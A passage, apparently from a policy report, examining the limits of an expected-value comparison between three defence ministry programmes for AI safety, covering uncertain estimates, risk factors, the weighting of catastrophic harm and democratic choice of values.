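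The lesson applies to work that is slow to build up. A ministry can wait to buy equipment that a factory can deliver in three months, or to issue an order that takes effect overnight. Paying early for a small team of researchers who could expand the work quickly makes more sense than starting all of programme B at once.

### What the calculation leaves out

The arithmetic makes the percentages for the three programmes look much more certain than they are. Testers can measure whether programme A reduces errors, but nobody can measure how much B would reduce the damage from a disaster that has never happened. If B cut that loss by 20 per cent instead of 40, p would have to reach 15 per cent before B matched A.

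The programmes may also change p. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right about risk factors, making present systems safer could make a later disaster less likely. Lowering p by one percentage point would add 10 to the value of programme A. But if the ministry improved present systems by rushing new weapons into service, and this raised p by one point, programme A would lose a third of its benefit.

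A loss of 1,000 might be more than ten times as bad as a loss of 100, because a country can recover from many accidents but may not recover from a nuclear war. If ministers counted the disaster as a loss of 2,000, B would overtake A at 3.75 per cent instead of 7.5. The calculation also does not show who suffers. Foreign civilians might bear most of the near-term losses, while a disaster could fall on the ministry's own citizens, and adding the two together treats them as equally important to the ministry.

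According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr associated autocracies with judging risks only by their expected direct costs, because this turns a question about values into an automatic calculation. Democracies also consider how people feel about different kinds of harm, such as one disaster that kills thousands versus many accidents that each kill a few. Elected representatives should decide how much weight to give each kind of harm and explain their choice in public. Analysts can then work out what follows from those weights.

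Finally, the ministry in the example chooses only once for ten years. A real ministry could review its spending every year or two, using warning indicators to revise p and test results to revise the benefits. Programme C would then be worth more than in the table, because testers would produce some of the evidence for the next decision.
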